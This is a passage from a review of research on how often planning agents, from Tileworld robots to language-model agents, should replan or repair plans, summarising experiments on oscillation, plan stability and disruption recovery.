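The adaptive agent reconsidered more often when planning took longer. This is surprising because in Tewari's model a higher planning cost makes an agent more willing to keep its old plan. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes appear and disappear during a longer planning period, so the agent needs to replan sooner. But their Tileworld rule counts the holes that appear during planning and does not subtract the time that planning takes. The result may come from that omission, so it is weak evidence that slow planners should plan more often.

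Schut and Wooldridge also told the agent how fast the world was changing, an advantage most agents lack, and that rate stayed the same throughout a run. The agent did not know when or where a hole would appear, so its rule works more like an adjustable replanning interval than a trigger. Schut and Wooldridge contrast their approach with one by Manuela Veloso and colleagues, in which the agent monitors the facts its plan depends on and replans if one changes. Choosing those facts takes detailed knowledge of the task.

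### Subtasks based on outdated facts

An agent with a complicated task relies on many earlier conclusions, and one of them can become false while the plan seems to be going well. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) examines this problem in agents that divide a task into subtasks and store conclusions for each one.

One example comes from TacAir-Soar, a system that pilots simulated military aircraft. Its agents have over 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten levels deep. When deadly force is allowed, an agent chooses a defensive attack if enemy planes outnumber friendly ones, and an offensive attack otherwise. Suppose it counts three enemy planes and two friendly ones and begins a defensive attack. If one enemy plane flees, the numbers are equal and the agent should switch to an offensive attack. But its stored enemy count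 is still three, so it continues with the wrong tactic. Meanwhile, other friendly agents may act as if it has switched.

A truth maintenance system records the reasons for a conclusion and automatically withdraws the conclusion when those reasons no longer hold. It can't do this for assumptions, which the agent stores without recorded reasons. The count of enemy planes has to be an assumption, because the agent must remember which planes it has already identified and leave out those not taking part in the fight.

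Wray and Laird prefer to have the agent's architecture check whether stored assumptions still hold, using a method they call Dynamic Hierarchical Justification. A designer could instead write a rule for every event that makes an assumption false, but would then have to anticipate how each subtask might affect all the others. Wray and Laird report, from theoretical and empirical analysis, that their method efficiently keeps an agent's reasoning consistent.

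The example supports reconsidering plans more often in a fast-changing world, but only when a fact behind the plan has changed. An agent that recounted the planes before every action would also notice the departure, but it would recount them even when nothing had happened. An agent that reconsidered only after a failed action might never notice, because a defensive attack can succeed even when an offensive one would be better.

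### Keeping most of the old plan

An agent that knows its plan no longer works has to decide how much of it to replace. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared replanning from scratch with repairing the existing plan. The repair method, built on the automated planning program LPG, produced plans that stayed closer to the originals, and it could do so more efficiently than replanning from scratch.

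*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) cites this result in a comparison of three algorithms for repairing hierarchical plans, which divide large tasks into smaller ones. It gives military operations and warehouse automation as examples of settings where an outside event or another agent's action can make a planned step impossible. In a warehouse, a robot that keeps most of its route is easier for other robots to plan around.

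Fox and colleagues give separate arguments for the value of stability. Their experiments measured how much of the old plan survives and how efficiently the program finds the new one. These results don't establish that an agent with a more stable plan completes more tasks, especially if the old plan was poor.

How stability is measured also matters. Tewari's plan distance ignores order, so swapping the first two steps of a five-step plan gives a distance of zero, even though the agent's next action has changed and anyone waiting for it will notice. A measure has to account for order to detect frequent changes of direction.

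### Small changes that redirect a robot

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes how a robot on a grid can keep changing direction when almost nothing around it has changed. Such a robot might plan with A*, a standard route-finding method that ranks routes by their cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost.

Suppose a wall leaves a robot with two equally long routes to its goal, one starting to the right and the other starting upwards. A trivial detail, such as a rounding error or the order in which the program stores the routes, can determine which one the planner chooses. The robot first chooses the route to the right. When it replans a moment later, another rounding error may favour the upward route, or the robot may give slightly more weight to risk because its battery has warmed up. If no rule makes the robot keep its first choice, its next move can alternate between right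 and up. Howard calls this "action flip-flop".

But as in the corridor with two exits, a planner that takes distance into account should soon stop switching, because one completed step makes the chosen route two steps shorter than the other. A rounding error is too small to outweigh that difference. The switching can continue only if the robot replans before it completes a step, or if its cost estimates fluctuate by two steps or more.

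Plan churn affects more of the route. In Howard's example, the costs of three early squares vary by about 1% at each clock tick, and the robot replans each time. Suppose there are three routes with an average cost of 20, and each starts with three squares of its own that cost about 1 each. The total cost of a route then varies between 19.97 and 20.03. Until the robot has moved far enough to break the tie, it keeps changing its first steps to follow whichever route currently has the lowest cost. Switching reduces the total cost by at most 0.06, or 0.3%, and that reduction may disappear at the next tick. The robot also stops and starts, and people working alongside it can't predict its next move.

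A robot may also fail to move at all. Howard calls this paralysis and suggests it can occur when the options are nearly equal and committing to one carries a small penalty. Each time the robot replans, waiting one more tick then looks slightly better than committing, although waiting indefinitely is the worst choice.

Howard's simplest loop comes from a robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest "fear" value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and the lowest of its neighbours is square B, at 0.3. B's other neighbours have a value of 0.4, so the robot returns to A and the cycle repeats forever. Howard calls this a perseveration loop, although the robot makes a new choice at every step and isn't sticking to a failed plan. The loop occurs because the rule ignores the goal. Planning less often would not help if the robot used the same rule to plan several steps at once, because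 its plan would be A, B, A, B.

### Detectors and remedies

Howard pairs each pattern with a detector that runs while the robot is moving. The detector for plan churn counts how often the robot replans within a recent period and measures how much the start of the plan changes. The change is scored as the Levenshtein distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another) divided by the length of the plan. Swapping the first two steps of a five-step plan gives a distance of 2 and a score of 0.4, while a count of actions would miss the change.

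Churn requires frequent replanning and large changes to the plan, so it makes sense to measure both. A robot that replans often but keeps producing the same plan wastes only computation, and one large change after a long quiet period may be a sound response to an obstacle. To find loops, the detector stores the robot's recent positions and looks for a cycle of two or three squares that lasts longer than a brief interruption.

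The proposed remedies make it harder for a small fluctuation to redirect the robot:

- With a short commitment, the robot keeps its chosen route for a few steps. This works well against flip-flop, since even one completed step can break a tie, but the robot needs an exception for sudden hazards.
- With a switching margin just above 0.06, the robot in the churn example would make no pointless changes, but it could still take a new shortcut that saved two steps.
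- With smoothing, the robot averages its cost estimates over several ticks. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces random variation to a tenth, but it also delays the response to a real change.
- With a penalty for undoing the last move, the robot can leave the loop between A and B. The penalty has to exceed 0.3, because A is that much more attractive than the squares on the far side of B.

Howard calls these safety measures "putative", and the calculations above support them only in very small examples. They also don't help a robot whose estimates are consistently wrong. Howard shows this with a robot that has learned to avoid certain places. It takes long detours around them even when it can see the whole map and a safe route exists. A switching margin could make this worse by keeping the robot on its detour. Howard therefore argues for searching automatically for simulated worlds that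 expose such failures, and for redesigning the robot when local fixes are not enough.

### Applying the results to language-model agents

The planners in these simulations have explicit costs and states. Schut and Wooldridge's agent has the exact distance to each hole, so a cautious agent in Tileworld changes its target only when the world changes. A language model can write a different plan for the same input, so a language-model agent that replans at every step may also change its plan at random. The simulations may therefore underestimate the harm from constant replanning.

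These simulations may also exaggerate the harm from replanning too rarely. A bold agent in Tileworld keeps walking towards a hole that has vanished, because it only carries out the next step between plans. A language model usually chooses each action after reading the latest result, even when it keeps the same written plan. The agent repairing the web shop could notice that a file has moved and open it in its new location without replanning.

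Planning speed matters less in many of the tasks that people give to language-model agents. The files in the web shop stay the same while the model thinks, so slow planning adds expense and delay but doesn't make the task harder. Unlike Schut and Wooldridge's agent, the web-shop agent can't see its whole world at the start. It discovers most of the surprises that should change its plan by opening files and running tests. It might therefore base its replanning on how much it has learned since its last plan, even if the world hasn't changed.

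A switching margin is harder to set without explicit costs. The scaffold could ask the model to score the old plan and the new one, but the scores may vary between calls. A designer could measure this variation by repeating the same comparison many times, then set the margin above it, just as a margin above 0.06 stops the churn on Howard's grid. Levenshtein distance also needs adapting, because a model can describe the same step in different words. Comparing the files and commands that each plan mentions would avoid some false alarms.

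Wray and Laird's problem applies more directly to language model agents. If the agent writes early on that the shop has only one discount rule, that sentence may stay in the model's context after the owner adds a second rule. An ordinary context doesn't record which later decisions relied on the sentence, so the scaffold has no basis for selecting which subgoals to reopen unless the designer makes the agent record the assumptions behind each one.

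*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older families of agent architecture with modern language-model agents. It describes how belief-desire-intention agents commit to plans to guard against goal drift and endless replanning. It finds parts of this mechanism in modern systems, but one of the five gaps it lists is the combination of persistent intentions, rules for reconsidering them, and control over the agent's current method. It treats the benefit of filling this gap as a hypothesis to test, since a mechanism that helped older agents may not help those built on language models.

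## Experiments that vary how often language-model agents replan

Paglieri and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the Tileworld experiments for a language model. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, two text-based tasks and made it write a plan every *k* steps, with *k* set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Another version never planned. Each version attempted each task 100 times, without any training for it.

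### A graph and a survival game

In Partially-Observable Graph Search (POGS), which the team built for the experiments, the agent moves between numbered nodes to reach a target node. It sees only the connections near its current position, so it discovers dead ends along the way. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, finds food and fights monsters. The agent picks one of 17 actions at each step and earns a reward for each of 22 achievements.

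At a planning step, the researchers told the model to review its observations and previous plan, then make a high-level plan for completing the task. At the other steps, they told it to look at its plan and choose an action. The agent therefore went back to the overall task each time it planned, although it could see and copy the old plan.

In both tasks, the agent did best at intermediate intervals. In Crafter, the best interval was four steps. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

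| Schedule | Crafter score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Never plans | 0.343 | 560 |
| Plans every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Plans every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

The agent scored slightly higher when it planned at every step than when it had no plan, but the gain was only about a sixth of the gain from planning every four steps. Even the larger gain was small. If the score is the share of the 22 achievements that the agent unlocked, it averaged about 7.5 achievements with no plan, 7.7 when planning at every step and 8.3 when planning every four steps. With 100 games per schedule, the gap between the last two is at least twice its standard error (a common threshold for ruling out chance) only if the standard deviation between games was below about 2.3 achievements. Four steps was also the best of several intervals, so luck probably raised its score a little. On their own, the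 Crafter scores are modest evidence that planning at every step does harm.

### Stepping back to the previous node

A low score doesn't show that an agent oscillated, so Paglieri and colleagues looked for oscillation more directly by counting how often the agent in POGS returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. An agent that walks from node 4 to node 7 and back to node 4 has backtracked once.

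The agent backtracked most when it planned at every step, and it reached the target less often than when it planned less frequently. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that planning too often makes the agent keep changing its mind. But the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, so a high backtracking count alone doesn't show whether an agent plans too much or too little. The evidence of excessive planning comes only from comparing different planning intervals.

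The measure has other weaknesses. If node 7 is a dead end, going back to node 4 is the right move, but it counts as backtracking. An agent that repeatedly circles through nodes 4, 7 and 9 has a count of zero. An agent that fails to find the target also walks for longer and has more chances to backtrack, so some of the backtracking may result from failure rather than cause it. Counting backtracks per step and leaving out returns from dead ends would give a better measure of oscillation.

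### More text, and plans that disappear

The agent that planned at every step wrote more than three times as much text as the one that planned every four steps, but Paglieri and colleagues' scaffold limits how much this text can distract the model. It keeps at most 16 past observations and deletes the old plan whenever the model writes a new one, so both agents had only one plan in context at a time.

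Deleting old plans creates a different problem for the comparison. When the agent writes its third plan, it can see the second but not the first. It may return to the first plan with only the record of its actions to show that it already dropped it. An agent that plans every four steps loses old plans in the same way, but less often, so some of the harm from frequent planning may come from lost plans. An agent with a list of its rejected plans might cope better with frequent planning. An experiment could test this by running every interval twice, once keeping the old plans and once deleting them.

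Language models often choose better when they write out their reasoning first, which should also have favoured the agent that did so before every action. It still scored lower than an agent that did so before one action in four, so too little reasoning is unlikely to explain its lower score.

### Other models and a text adventure

Paglieri and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more models, Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and added three tasks from TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. They report that an intermediate planning frequency generally worked best, but the detailed results fit this pattern less neatly.

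The small Llama model's performance in Crafter and TextWorld fell sharply as it planned more. Never planning lowered its performance less than the large model's. This fits the corridor example, in which an unreliable planner loses more each time it chooses again.

Gemini did markedly worse in Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to put around its private reasoning. In POGS, it did better with no plan, or with a plan every 16 steps, than with more frequent plans. Most attempts ended before step 17, so planning every 16 steps nearly always meant planning once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the graph was too easy for Gemini to need a plan. In TextWorld, planning helped only moderately and the scores were noisy.

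Gemini's performance in POGS did not clearly peak at intermediate planning frequencies. Across these checks, frequent planning hurt performance more consistently than occasional planning helped it. The benefit of occasional planning depends on whether the task is hard enough for a plan to help.

### Teaching a model when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues think their prompts telling models to plan only when necessary failed because the instruction was too abstract. To follow it, a model would have to estimate how much better a new plan would be than the current one. A prompt gives the model no feedback on which of its past plans were worth making.

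Reinforcement learning can supply that feedback, because it makes the decisions that led to higher rewards more likely. The team first had the large Llama model play 1,024 games of Crafter, using 16 different planning prompts and a planning interval picked at random between 2 and 12 steps for each game. They then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to imitate both the plans and the actions, and trained a control model on the same actions without the plans. Reinforcement learning followed, with Crafter's achievements as the reward.

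| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

After both stages of training, the small model did slightly better than the large untrained model did at its best replanning interval. With reinforcement learning alone, being free to plan made the small model worse, and it wrote more than six times as much text as the fully trained model. The model did not learn from reward alone to plan well or to stop planning. It first needed examples of an agent that sometimes plans and sometimes just acts.

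During reinforcement learning, the model that had first been trained by imitation came to plan less often and write shorter plans. This result depended on the training settings. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized frequent planning in early experiments, agents often stopped planning altogether. When they let the model drift too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation, it tended to plan once at the start of a game and never again. In a later test, a small penalty on each token in a plan reduced planning but hardly changed the scores. The team suggests that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write down much of its planning.

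The team compared the trained agent with one trained never to plan, but not with one trained in the same way to plan at a fixed interval. The gain from 0.298 to 0.387 could therefore come from learning to write and follow good plans, from learning when to write them, or from both.

Some direct evidence about when agents replan comes from Paglieri and colleagues, who had another language model, GPT-5 mini, judge the plans from 100 games. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed within 15 steps from 16% to 20%, and the share that it replaced for a good reason from 35% to 41%. Even after training, at least 39% of plans were neither completed within 15 steps nor replaced for a reason the judge accepted. Some of these may have been long plans still in progress, but others were probably valid plans that the agent abandoned.

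The trained agent also did better when people wrote its plans. After about 20 attempts, it collected a diamond and so completed Crafter. It never did this with its own plans. The people also chose when to change the plan, so better timing may have contributed to the result along with better plans.

### Full plans and single steps

Planning before every action doesn't always lower an agent's score. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with writing one full plan, using agents that answer questions by searching databases and documents.

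In one example, the agent has to find out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. With a full plan, the agent writes four tool calls at the start: find Google, find Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two companies. It runs them in order and replans the remaining calls only if one returns no valid result. The step-by-step agent writes one call, reads the result and then writes the next.

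Otani and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions and ran each combination three times. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, the two approaches differed by less than four percentage points in accuracy. Both were less accurate on questions that needed longer chains of calls, and the drop was generally similar. The step-by-step agents read two to three times as many tokens as the others.

In most of the comparisons, accuracy was equal, so constant planning wasted computation but didn't make the agents less successful. Planning step by step sometimes helped. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it made Qwen3-235B 9.8 points more accurate. The advantage on HotpotQA was statistically significant for both Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini in a regression that controlled for question difficulty.

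Both exceptions in the other direction came from Gemini-3-Flash, which was 15.4 points less accurate when working step by step on one set of database questions and 17.2 points less accurate on another. Otani and colleagues traced the problem to loops, which they measured by counting the tasks in which the agent made the same call with identical arguments at least twice.

| Questions (Gemini-3-Flash) | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Tasks with repeats, full plan | Tasks with repeats, step by step |
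|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 90.8% | 87.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% | 1.9% | 29.3% |
| WebQSP | 81.5% | 79.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| HotpotQA, combined questions | 54.5% | 51.9% | 5.9% | 45.5% |

On the four database sets, the step-by-step agent lost more accuracy the more often it repeated calls. This pattern did not hold on HotpotQA, where Gemini repeated calls in nearly half of the tasks but lost only 2.6 points. On the same set, GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of tasks when it planned step by step and in 6.3% with a full plan, yet its accuracy differed by only 1.2 points. An agent could make up to 30 calls per task, so it could often waste a few without failing the task.

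One pair of logs suggests how the loops arise. The task was to find out whether John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, both film directors, was also a writer and producer. After several failed searches, the step-by-step agent repeated its last search for Schlesinger's occupations word for word. After its own searches failed, the agent with a full plan switched to Albert and reworded its searches. Otani and colleagues conjecture that having to write out the rest of the plan, up to the final answer, encourages the model to change its approach.

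If they are right, the step-by-step agent's problem was how far ahead it planned. It could change course before every call but persisted with what had already failed, which is perseveration, not thrashing. The comparison can't settle this because the two agents differed in both how often they planned and how much they planned each time. Testing an agent that wrote out the whole remaining plan after every call, as the agent in Crafter did, would separate the two effects.

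Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions with stable tools. They expect that step-by-step planning may still be better when an agent has to explore before it can decide what to do, or when its environment is highly uncertain. Their set-up also made full plans easier to write. Each prompt included ten worked examples chosen for their similarity to the question, so the agent could often predict the form of the solution before making a call. The agent replanned only after a call returned nothing valid, so a wrong answer that looked valid would not have triggered replanning.

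Their experiments also concern individual tool calls rather than a task's larger subgoals, so they provide little evidence about how often an agent should re-derive those subgoals.

### Replanning on unfamiliar websites

Websites are a better test of exploration, since an agent usually doesn't know what a site contains until it looks. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* used 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the deals at a particular theme park. The agent, based on GPT-5-nano, wrote a list of subgoals and tried to achieve each one by clicking, typing and following links. After repeated failures on a subgoal, it replanned once. If it judged that it could salvage the old plan, it wrote the remaining steps. Otherwise, it wrote a completely new plan.

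Besides helping the agent complete more subgoals, replanning substantially raised the share of tasks in which it succeeded. But the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language. It fell from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal language that states what each step requires and achieves. (The fall in the matched share of the agent's own steps, which the first section gave as 79.6% to 65.0%, was probably smaller. The paper's text has 79.6%, but its table has 70.6%, which fits the other figures.)

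A plan can look less like a human's without being worse. The people who marked out the human subgoals already knew how to complete the task, while the agent had just learned which links and menus worked for it. The instructions for replanning may also have lowered the match. If the agent decided to save its old plan, it had to list only the remaining steps, so completed steps could appear to be missing. This would help explain why the share of human steps missing from the formal plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the share hardly changed for plans in ordinary language.

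The replanning agent also had a second attempt at the task. To separate the effect of the new plan from that of the extra attempt, the study would need another agent that tried again with its old plan. Even with subgoals written by people, the agent succeeded in only 36.4% of tasks, and 34.2% of its actions changed nothing on the page. Planning more or less often would do little to help an agent that clicks on the wrong button. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an even larger share of actions that changed nothing, gained little from replanning.

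The agent in *WebDART* (2025) revises its subtasks when it discovers something on a page that could shorten the work, such as a filter or a way of sorting results. For example, an agent looking for a shop's cheapest kettle might plan to open every product page, then find that it can sort the list by price. With GPT-4o, replanning cut the average number of steps on shopping tasks from 32.9 to 18.2 and raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.5%. A second set of tasks, in which the agent manages a shop, did not show the same saving. *WebDART* attributes this to the fact that those tasks require the filters and sorting tools anyway.

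With replanning, the agent's journeys became 45% shorter, whereas thrashing would have lengthened them. The agent revised its plan only after discovering something, so the result supports replanning in response to new information. It doesn't show what would happen if the agent also replanned when it had found nothing.

### The case for replanning after every action

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, defend replanning after every action if the agent looks ahead first. They argue that an agent that simply takes the most promising next step can get trapped early and never recover.

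Their proof is short. Suppose an agent rates action *a* above action *b*. We can then construct a world where *a* leads nowhere and *b* leads, one step later, to a reward of *M*. The agent chooses *a* and gets nothing. Since *M* can be as large as we like, there is no limit to how much the agent can lose. Looking one step further ahead would save it here, but rewards can lie further off. An agent that looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps can still lose at least

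*R* · ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋

in the worst case, where *R* is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 13 steps, an agent that looks three steps ahead could miss three of the largest rewards.

These results show that traps can exist, but not that they are common. For evidence, Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by following links through a network of facts, and they constructed traps that looked good at the first step. The step-by-step agent chose the trap 55.6% of the time. After its first mistake of any kind, it recovered only 5.4% of the time.

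The alternative, FLARE, simulates several possible sequences of actions, each three steps long by default. A language model compares and scores the simulated outcomes, and the program uses these scores to rate the available first actions. The agent takes the highest-rated one, then searches again from its new position. FLARE chose the trap 17.8% of the time and recovered from 29.7% of first mistakes. On one of the three sets of questions, it raised average accuracy from 59.8% to 71.8%.

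Wang and colleagues have the agent commit to only one action before searching again, because a language model's scores are unreliable. Committing to a whole sequence would lock in any early error, whereas a new search can correct it. This reasoning seems to contradict the corridor example, where an unreliable planner was a reason to plan less often.

Both arguments can be right, depending on whether the agent knows more when it chooses again. Suppose a planner picks the better of two routes 60% of the time, and its errors on separate choices are independent. If it chooses again with no new information, it will still be right 60% of the time, but it will change its choice 48% of the time, and half of those changes will be for the worse. Suppose instead that a few steps of exploration or a deeper search raise its accuracy to 90% before the second choice. It will then change its choice 42% of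 the time, and six out of seven changes will correct a mistake. The two planners change routes about equally often, so counting changes would hardly distinguish them, although only the second benefits from choosing again.

Limited commitment contributed less than looking ahead in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. A ReAct agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks. Adding a search over possible futures, with full commitment to the result, raised this by 12.2 points to 73.5%. FLARE, which searches again after every action, reached 77.8%. Replanning after every action accounts for at most about 4.3 points, because FLARE also has its own methods for narrowing down the options and reusing earlier scores, which may explain part of the difference. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues also class as fully committed, reached 77.4%.

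FLARE removed most of the early traps, and its remaining failures came mainly from too little exploration and from poor decisions about when to stop, including loops. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the limits of the search, but they did not vary the number of actions between searches, so constant replanning may also have contributed.

The approach also needs a way to simulate actions before taking them. In the networks of facts, the agent could follow a link in simulation and see exactly where it led, and every network contained an answer. An agent repairing a web shop could do something similar by testing each change in a copy of the shop. An agent negotiating with a supplier would have to guess how the supplier would respond, and a wrong guess could mislead every new search in the same way.

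*Plan-and-Act* (2025) aims to improve plans for web tasks by training one copy of Llama-3.3-70B to plan and another to carry out the plans. Paglieri and colleagues cite it as a design that always plans. A planner trained for its task should gain more from frequent replanning than an untrained one, because its new plans are more likely to be good. But the paper's experiments on dynamic replanning used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than the main system's, so any difference between the two could come from the training as well as from how often the agent replans.

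### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. On an unfamiliar website, an agent's first plan is largely guesswork, and a few minutes of exploration can reveal a menu or filter that allows a much better plan. When a question comes with ten worked examples and a fixed set of tools, most results only confirm what the agent expected. In Crafter, a monster can make a plan obsolete in one step, but many steps of walking or gathering wood change nothing relevant to the plan, so an agent that plans at every step often has no useful new information.

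The effect of planning also depends on the quality of the plans. The small Llama model scored lower the more it planned, but after it was trained on examples, planning raised its score. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models that plan more consistently may lose much less by replanning at every step than Llama-3.3-70B did in Crafter, and the best interval between their plans may be shorter.

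The agents also did different things each time they planned. In Crafter, the model wrote a few sentences about what to do and could not test them. FLARE compared the simulated results of its options, which gave it a basis for choosing between plans. The step-by-step agents of Otani and colleagues planned only the next call, so they had no multi-step plan to abandon. A finding about one of these agents may not apply to another, even if both plan before every action.

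An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping FLARE's search fixed and varying how many actions the agent takes between searches. Having the agent replan at the same intervals without the search would then show whether looking ahead removes the harm from frequent planning or only offsets it with better choices. If it removes the harm, the best interval should be close to one action with the search and longer without it.

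## Experiments on how much of a plan to keep after a disruption

Another group of experiments compares ways of revising a plan after a disruption. The researchers give an agent a plan, cancel a flight or make a tool fail, and check whether the agent still reaches the goal. Some also measure how much of the original plan the agent keeps. This second measure distinguishes an agent that replaces only the broken step from one that also discards nine sound steps, even when both reach the goal.

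### More attempts or better plans

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write action sequences for a simulated household robot. In one experiment, the model could replan up to three times after a failure, with its earlier attempts and the error messages in its prompt. Success rose from 65.2% to 77.4%, and errors from missing steps fell from 25.3% to 14.1%. Errors from unnecessary steps rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model overdid some actions while modifying its earlier attempts. The extra steps may be a side effect of replanning, but the rise is too small to be good evidence of that.

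In a second experiment, actions failed at random. Replanning raised success from 50% to 65% when 5% of actions failed, from 15% to 55% when 10% failed, and from 5% to 45% when 20% failed. But the replanning agent had up to four attempts and the other agent had one. If a plan has ten steps and each fails 10% of the time, an agent would succeed 35% of the time with one attempt and 82% of the time with up to four attempts at the same plan. Extra attempts alone could therefore explain a gain of this size.

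*AEROS* (2026) describes a similar test with a robot whose alignment step failed 30% of the time. An agent with a fixed plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials and took 3.7 steps on average. An agent that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100 and took 4.4 steps on average. These averages fit a four-step task in which the fixed plan ends a step early after a failed alignment (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7) and the replanning agent repeats the alignment until it works (4 + 0.3/0.7 ≈ 4.4). If the task worked this way, replanning after every step wasted no actions, but replanning only after a failed alignment would probably have worked as well with fewer than the five plans the agent made per trial.

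### One trip, three revisions

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, measured both whether the revision succeeded and how much of the plan survived. They took travel itineraries that a customer had already accepted and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. In 500 cases, they removed one item. A valid trip was still possible in 375 of these. In the other 125, a conflict over a required hotel made the request impossible, and the right response was to report this. In another 200 cases, they removed two or three items at once, but a valid trip was always still possible.

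A made-up trip shows how their three methods differ. A traveller has booked a Friday morning flight to Melbourne, a hotel, a museum visit that afternoon, the zoo on Saturday, a gallery on Sunday and an evening flight home. The airline cancels the morning flight, but a noon flight still has seats.

In full replanning, a language model turns the original request into a list of requirements, such as dates and budget. A constraint solver called Z3 then looks for any set of available bookings that meets them. The solver doesn't use the old itinerary, so besides choosing the noon flight, it might make three unnecessary changes: a different hotel, a park instead of the zoo and another flight home.

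Hierarchical repair uses the IPyHOPPER algorithm, one of those compared in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, without a language model. It rebuilds a tree of tasks from the old itinerary, simulates the trip until something fails, and replans the task that contains the failure. Here that task is getting to Melbourne, so it books the noon flight and keeps everything else. If the new flight didn't fit the rest of the trip, it would replan a larger task higher up the tree.

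In local editing, a language model reads the itinerary and the cancellation, then adds, replaces or deletes individual items. The model would probably replace the cancelled flight with the one at noon. The model gets a second round in case its first edit needs correcting, and more rounds if several items are lost.

In the following results, the two methods that need a language model use Gemini 3.8 Flash. Correctly reporting that a request is impossible counts as success.

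| Method | Success, one item lost | Old plan kept | Success, several items lost | Old plan kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

The shares of the plan kept were calculated only from successful revisions, so a method could look better by succeeding only on easy cases. To check this, Yuan and colleagues compared full replanning and hierarchical repair on the 346 single-loss cases that both solved. Hierarchical repair made exactly one change per case, while full replanning averaged 6.8, so nearly six of full replanning's changes per case were unnecessary.

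Small changes did not always take less computation. When one item was lost, local editing used about 23,500 tokens per case, compared with about 1,400 for full replanning, which leaves the search to the solver. Hierarchical repair used no tokens and usually finished in about two seconds, but when several items were lost, it reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 cases.

### Why repair kept more of the plan

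Full replanning changed so much because the solver was not set up to favor the old bookings. A solver that looked for the valid trip with the fewest changes could also replan from scratch and keep most of the itinerary. The result therefore applies to replanning that ignores the old plan, and may not hold for other full replanners. *Plan stability*, the 2006 comparison by Fox and colleagues, also found that repair kept plans closer to the originals than replanning did.

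The disruptions were also well suited to repair. When several items were lost, successful hierarchical repairs made an average of 2.23 changes, the same as the average number of lost items. The two averages also matched for local editing with all three language models tested. Replacing the lost items was therefore generally enough, and the damage rarely spread to other bookings. In Tewari's model, such shallow damage falls below the threshold at which an agent should replan.

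Full replanning can do better when a disruption to one part of a plan affects other parts. Suppose the only remaining flight to Melbourne lands after the museum closes. Yuan and colleagues' version of hierarchical repair tries to replace only the lost items, so it can change the flight but not the museum visit, and it fails. Full replanning can change both, and it isn't excessive when a smaller change can't produce a valid trip.

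The measured advantage of full replanning was small. With Gemini, when several items were lost, full replanning solved 19 cases that hierarchical repair missed and failed in 11 that hierarchical repair solved. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The 12 timeouts alone could explain the gap of eight cases. With the other two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash, full replanning solved 85.5% and 84.0% of these cases, fewer than hierarchical repair. The three methods also differed in the feedback they received and the replacements they could consider, so these results don't isolate the effect of keeping more of the plan.

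The two methods mostly failed on different trips. At least one of them solved 197 of the 200 cases with several items lost, and 373 of the 375 solvable cases with one item lost. An agent that tried hierarchical repair first and replanned only if the repair failed could therefore have succeeded almost every time while keeping most bookings. But the agent would need to recognise when a repair had failed. Timeouts are obvious, but it would need a reliable check to catch an itinerary that breaks the customer's budget.

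### Failures that an agent has to notice

Every method in the travel experiment received a list of the lost items. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested agents that had to discover for themselves that something had gone wrong. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. A task might require an agent to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. Each task runs once with working tools and once with each of four kinds of failure:

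- A visible, temporary failure returns an error such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", and the tool works when the agent calls it again.
- A visible, permanent failure returns an error such as "Tool Not Found" every time.
- A hidden, temporary failure returns wrong data in the normal format, such as a stock count of −5, but only on the first call.
- A hidden, permanent failure returns wrong data every time.

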